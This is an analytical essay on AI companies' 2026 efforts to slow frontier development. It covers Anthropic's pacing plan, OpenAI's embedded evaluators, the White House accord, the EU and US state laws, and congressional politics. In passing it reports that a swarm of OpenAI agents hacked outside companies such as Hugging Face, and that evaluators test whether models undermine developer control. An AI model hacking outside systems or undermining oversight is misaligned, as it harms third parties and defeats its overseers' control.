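Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. One example in the February statement is the several hundred million dollars it lost by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money for a principle, but the principle concerned national security, and the cutoff put no pressure on competitors to make their models safer.

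Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this concession weakens the theory more than Amodei allows. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, so it induces others to run both races. He considers Anthropic's own standards far too low for superintelligence, which makes the trade-off a bad one even if every rival matches them. Amodei also accepts that a company behind the leader can still drive the race to the top, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could get much of the benefit without pushing the frontier forward.

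Mowshowitz likes the story about recruits but suspects that it overstates how much they care about responsible practices. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, and the company they turn down may then overestimate how much such practices matter to other candidates. He thinks the result is usually good but is based partly on a misunderstanding, which rivals may eventually notice.

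The disagreement depends on how good the best current practice is. If it is nearly good enough, raising every company to that level is worth some acceleration, but if it falls far short, having more time matters more than getting other companies to copy it. Anthropic's policy gives Mowshowitz some support, since the company recommends standards for the industry that it will not promise to meet alone.

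### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company's safety staff are usually the people best placed to notice when it falls short of its principles. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

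The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

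Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages, and both could be partly right. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and employees can break a rule while doing something useful. The rule could also be reasonable and still most restrict people whose work is to tell outsiders about problems.

The effect on other employees depends less on OpenAI's motives than on what those employees think the company will punish. A researcher who is unsure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have their own access to the company, but they too will need employees willing to tell them where to look.

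## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down

After Dario Amodei, a rival, called for the whole industry to slow down, Sam Altman promised outside assessors much the same access to OpenAI as its employees have. Four weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. This episode tests the argument that competitive pressure overrides ethical debate more directly than any other, because the people making the ethical case were under that pressure.

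### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched xAI that July. No laboratory paused, which Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, attributes to a collective action problem. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak for a pause to be useful.

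In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign, and their companies kept training more capable models.

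### From the employees' statement to Amodei's plan

*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, came from people whose work the earlier signatories had wanted to halt, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It was much more modest, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, and none of its 1,171 signatories promised to slow down.

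John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would be useful if the companies are in a stag hunt. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In June, Anthropic explained that it would not stop on its own because a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It said a useful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it.

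Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By early September, AI companies had temporarily slowed some of their work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdown was a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

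On 12 September Amodei published a plan for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's.
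2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei compared the step to banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's own staff. Evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable, though they don't slow a company down themselves.

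Within a day Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly supported embedded evaluators, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon joined them. The rivals agreed remarkably quickly, but on the step that would slow them down the least.

The White House was less enthusiastic. On 29 September Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. When President Xi visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump made it clear that he wanted little more than that. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted him as saying, "I didn't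 want to do anything, because we're leading."

### The White House accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI of every kind. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

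- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord created no new legal requirements and set no penalty for companies that ignore it. The companies were already taking some of the steps it called for or had promised to. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the end of the matter.

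None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The companies also write the controls that the auditor checks, so a company could pass the audit with weak controls if they work as designed.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a government task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates do make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor.

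### What OpenAI's assessors can see

Tests run shortly before a model's release come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model alone.

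Six days after Amodei's essay, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, including Hinton, tried to define proper access for evaluators. Their letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to be independent of the company, protected from retaliation, and free to publish. OpenAI's own principles, published on 22 September, include giving a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

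On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

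The terms fall short of what the letter asked for. This comparison draws on details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI's assessors get |
|---|---|
| The access of a highly privileged employee | Selected models, data and records, but not the internal messaging system |
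| Candid, private talks with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Publication, with cuts only to protect specific interests | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information but not to hide bad results |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four, each with its own subject |

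Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. She thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list.

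Altman has therefore kept only part of his promise. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The right to describe the restrictions openly is still valuable because it lets outsiders compare the pledge with what OpenAI delivered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the deal.

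Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview its staff. METR reported in early November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic probably would not have chosen to publicize that finding eight weeks after its chief executive had called for a slowdown, which suggests that it did not control what METR published.

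### Two weeks and six weeks

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, contained the first restrictions that clearly burdened Anthropic. He outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing by government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version "as an experiment". It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other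 safety projects.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial compared with a lead of three months. This is the form of unilateral restraint that Carlsmith called burning a lead. Outsiders can't yet confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, although its embedded evaluators might be able to.

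These measures delay AI much less than their length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 10 percent faster. A 14-day wait would then set the company back less than a day and a half. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait would set the company back a week. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when Amodei thinks it is needed.

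Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, have estimated the overall effect. Both analyses assume that the wait applies throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
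|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

In Lifland's model, postponing the pretraining has even less effect. It delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But they would have to be very wrong for Amodei's measures to provide the extra year or two he said in September that he wanted before models become critically dangerous.

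The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He initially took the first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revised his estimate of the proposed speed to 85. Lifland is more welcoming and thinks a short wait is useful practice for a longer one.

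Both companies kept competing in other ways. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record. Postponing its training run didn't affect the models it already sold, and three days after the essay its Claude Fable 5.2 still topped Raschka's comparison of public models. The technology companies at the White House were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment.

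OpenAI gave up some business when it stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Altman also said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so delaying the sale did not mean forgoing new funding.

### A limit that rivals could measure

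Altman and Brockman made their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would move over time.

Such an agreement needs a way for rivals to compare their models' ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually greater ability. Researchers can calculate perplexity precisely if they agree on the text and how to divide it into words or parts of words.

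OpenAI had published figures for its own models in November. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

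The objection is serious because a limit that companies can evade may hide progress instead of slowing it. The nuclear powers had an easier task in 1963 because everyone could tell when a bomb exploded in the atmosphere. Still, two close rivals were publishing comparable figures about their models and arguing over how to measure a joint limit. The override argument gives little reason to expect this.

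### Antitrust law

In the United States, companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce as one of the worst violations. Good intentions are a poor defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to compete on price, and the society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, saying that courts may not consider whether competition itself is good or bad.

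A company may still slow down alone, as Anthropic did, and companies can usually agree on safety standards with less legal risk than on speed. The White House accord provides for regular meetings about standards. But a president's approval does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law, so an agreement on speed would be risky without legislation or some other legal protection.

Amodei acknowledged this problem in September when he wrote that the second step would need government support. The government could allow private agreements on pace despite antitrust law. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act, which the Defense Department had threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. Companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used that power in 2020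 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic.

### Verification and China

An agreement to wait before using a new model would be hard to check from outside, because the forbidden activity would be ordinary research on a company's own computers. Embedded evaluators could inspect records of which models the staff were using. OpenAI's four pilots focus mainly on whether models behave well and whether the company's safeguards work. METR's study of Anthropic measured how fast the company was progressing, which is closer to what a pacing agreement would need.

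Getting rival states to commit to a pause may be harder than verifying that they comply. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that rejects a pause, once promoted a neutral international organisation to determine who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it. It expects the same problem with AI.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also concluded that Anthropic's June proposal would be viable only if the United States and China both joined. Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with Beijing on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. This would protect the American lead, which gives American companies time to be careful, but China would have to accept the kind of permanent disadvantage that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

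How much China matters depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Raschka's figures suggest a lead of about three months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which is much longer than either estimate of the lead.

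Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This plan is a more serious response to the danger than Amodei's, but a three-month pause might use up the lead America would need if the talks failed. Trump, who described the contest with China as one with a winner, a loser and no "second place", has shown no interest in either plan.

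### Investors

Investors did not punish Anthropic for holding back in November. Its shares closed at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's second essay, up 15.9 percent. The week before, they had dipped below their initial offering price of $83, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One day's trading can't show why people bought the shares. Buyers may have liked the caution, or they may have concluded, as Lifland did, that six weeks would make little difference.

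AI stocks had fallen in September, when company leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. Investors can reasonably favor caution at one company, since it may prevent an expensive accident there, but still oppose an industry-wide slowdown that threatens the growth supporting all AI stocks. If investors think this way, they will tolerate modest unilateral restraint more easily than the coordinated restraint that Amodei says is necessary.

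### Why the companies called for it

The leaders say they acted from conviction. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, and Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in June, before the worst of the summer's incidents became public. Anthropic also lost time and staff because of steps he took. But he held similar beliefs during the years when Anthropic built models as fast as its rivals, so conviction alone doesn't explain why he called for a slowdown in 2026. He also says AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer.

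A frightening incident explains OpenAI's behaviour better. Altman promised to give evaluators access only after details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the field. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI's own staff had failed to persuade executives until an accident confirmed their warnings, which supports the override argument. But OpenAI could have responded to the accident by repairing the fault and saying little more. It endorsed embedded evaluators because outside researchers had already developed the idea and a rival had just publicly committed to it.

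Some critics, including Sacks, suspect a commercial motive, because a limit on progress benefits whichever company is ahead when it begins. The Fudan analysis likewise treats Anthropic's June proposal as part of a long-running strategy that also includes defence work, cybersecurity and lobbying. A reputation for safety does help Anthropic recruit staff and sell its models.

Parts of Amodei's plan fit that explanation badly. The waiting period would apply to companies that train the most capable models, so it would delay Anthropic before almost anyone else and would barely delay a start-up with a weaker model. Amodei also insists, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that following a new AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. A company trying to shield itself from competition would more likely have asked for that protection in exchange for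 accepting the rules.

The gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it wants in law is harder to interpret. A cynical company would accept a light restriction for itself and demand a heavier one for everybody, but so would a sincere company that feared losing its influence if it waited longer than its rivals. January should provide better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety is not good enough by then, and a longer delay would hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks if OpenAI kept training.

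## Public pressure and law on AI

No law requires Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, so the company could end it at any time. But the European Union and California now impose some duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to explain their safety measures and report what goes wrong. The public has had more success stopping data centres, usually for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI might become.

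### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It restricts some uses of AI and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

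The Act adds heavier duties for makers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally covers any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Makers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

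Worries about competition nearly kept these duties out of the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers write their own codes of conduct instead. They wanted to protect European companies such as the French start-up Mistral, which were behind their American rivals. The final text kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the largest models. Less than three months after that compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed lawmakers who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent champion.

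The same worries returned once the Act was in force. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The Commission said, correctly, that technical standards were not ready, but it also presented the change as part of a drive for competitiveness. The European Parliament and the member governments have since agreed to a delay.

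Most large developers comply with these duties through a code of practice published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. Several of them had already published frameworks voluntarily, but without a duty to submit them to a regulator that could fine them.

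The summary of training data is a bigger change. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details of the training data and cited "the competitive landscape" as one reason. The Act has partly reversed this kind of secrecy, which competition had encouraged, although the summaries are too general for rivals to learn much from.

### California and New York

Before the law now in force, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people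 used them and could hold back innovation.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and he signed it exactly a year after the veto. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most to do:

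- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and follow it
- publish a safety report with each new frontier model
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

The law also bars companies from punishing employees who report serious dangers. It has no shutdown requirement, mandatory audits or new liability for disasters. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

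Industry preference helps explain why SB 53 passed. Anthropic endorsed it and said it already did much of what the bill required. OpenAI was less keen and had urged Newsom to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead.

SB 53 requires practices that companies had started to neglect, so it does more than write existing habits into law. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. A large developer that releases a new frontier model in California must now publish the report by the time of release. Outsiders can also accuse a company of breaking the law if it breaks its own promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required.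 OpenAI denied the allegation.

But SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent it.

New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original text barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The Act still gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office to oversee the companies.

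California may be returning to the outside audits it gave up in 2024. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The laws do not require companies to hire these evaluators or auditors, but would make such a requirement easier to enforce later.

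### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, where Democrats and hardline Republicans opposed it in what The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) called a rare alliance. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Many opponents wanted to keep laws that protected children online or stopped companies from imitating musicians' voices. Others objected to Washington overruling the states, and fear of superintelligence played a small part.

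Republican lawmakers tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

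Supporters of a ban on state laws say that differing state rules would slow American companies down and help China. This argument combines two complaints, that the rules vary and that they are too strict. A single federal law as strict as California's would end the variation without loosening the rules. Only strictness affects how long safety work takes, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which seems unlikely to use up much of a three-month lead.

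By 2026, AI companies' wish for a single set of rules had given people who wanted stricter rules some leverage. A House draft in June offered to suspend state laws for three years in return for federal duties, but a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought those duties too weak. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models. State laws may be giving AI companies a reason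 to accept a federal law, much as DuPont came to favour an international limit on CFCs when it expected limits at home anyway.

### The safety bill blocked on 29 September

On the day company leaders signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier AI companies would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

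Cruz's objection stopped the bill because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier, a bill by the Republican John Kennedy to create an emergency "kill switch" for AI had failed by the same procedure (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Neither episode shows how many senators would have voted for the bills.

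Cruz called AI development an economic and ideological race with China. He also argued that Warner's bill gave the board too much power and that a federal law should deal with differing state laws. He warned Congress against acting hastily, which was fair because the bill did not yet have a number. He said he was working with senators from both parties on his own bill on catastrophic risk, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, had reported that morning that such talks were stuck.

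If the 45 days came on top of companies' own testing, American models would reach the public about six weeks later, which is half of a three-month lead. The delay would be shorter if the board worked alongside the company's testers. Under the terms that Roll Call describes, a company could still use a new model for its own research in the meantime, so the bill would have delayed customers' access more than it slowed AI progress.

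The obstacles to a federal law were competition with China, disagreement about who should hold the new powers, and President Trump's dislike of regulation. Competition between American companies cannot explain why Congress passed nothing, because a federal law would bind them all. Several of their leaders were asking for regulation while Trump and Congress were in no hurry, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

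### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter asking the candidates for Senate majority leader for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted outside evaluation of models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would go much further than the speed limit Amodei proposed.

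Such a ban is unlikely to become law soon. Hickenlooper estimates that the Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding Trump's veto would take two thirds of both chambers. A narrower law is more likely to pass because a few Republicans already want one. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, supports mandatory testing of models for national security risks before release.

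Congress can investigate companies without the president's approval. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans for inquiries into AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. A committee with the power to demand documents could find out, for instance, how OpenAI's executives handled the safety warnings they reportedly dismissed. Ignoring such warnings could then hurt a company even if no new law passes.

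### Local opposition to data centres

People who live near proposed data centres complain about higher electricity bills, water use, noise and lost farmland. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. Heatmap, a climate news site, found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, compared with six the year before.

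These totals exaggerate the effect on AI because they count planned investment over many years, and because developers can often build somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of the water it would use in a desert. Residents' opposition led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water, but the developer continued with the project outside the city.

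Even so, politicians respond quickly to this kind of pressure. Newsom signed seven laws on data centres' energy, water and land use in a single day in September 2026. Warner, whose state of Virginia has more data centres than any other, included federal minimum standards for them in his July legislative package (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package*). The day before Cruz blocked the safety bill, a weak measure on household electricity costs seemed to be almost the only AI legislation likely to pass before the election (News From The States, 2026, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*).

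Competitive pressure is weaker here because residents don't fall behind a rival by refusing a data centre. They give up some tax revenue and a few jobs, while the developer loses more. They act mostly out of self-interest, but as with the sonic boom, they also argue that it is unfair to burden them for other people's profit.

Blocking data centres is a crude way to make AI safer, because it slows careful companies as much as reckless ones and may send the computing power to a country with weaker rules. But if enough projects fail, AI development will slow. Some investors take that possibility seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares after the midterms to the new Congress. Reuters reported that investors feared slower data centre construction, but also doubted that AI spending would pay off.

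### What voters want, and how much they care

In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The guardrails question involved no trade-off, so it is weak evidence of how people weigh safety against competition. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or whether AI should develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. In the same survey, about four in five also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people seem to want both the rules and the lead, and Gallup did not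 ask which they would give up.

Broad support has little effect if people base their votes on other issues. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Smith says it was rarely the main issue. Both can be true, since an issue can come up in many races without deciding them. Electricity bills probably influence more votes than AI does. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices, by wide margins in a state that usually elects Republicans to such posts. They campaigned against rising bills, and data centres were part of the argument.

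The industry has spent heavily to discourage regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to back candidates who prefer one national standard to state laws. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

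Spending did not guarantee victory in the Illinois Democratic primaries in March 2026, where Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Many of the fund's advertisements were about immigration or other subjects and did not mention AI, which suggests that the fund did not expect its own cause to win votes. Spending can also influence politicians without defeating anyone, if they avoid discussing AI for fear of becoming a target. In October, Gold (2026) found in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their friendly reception at the White House.

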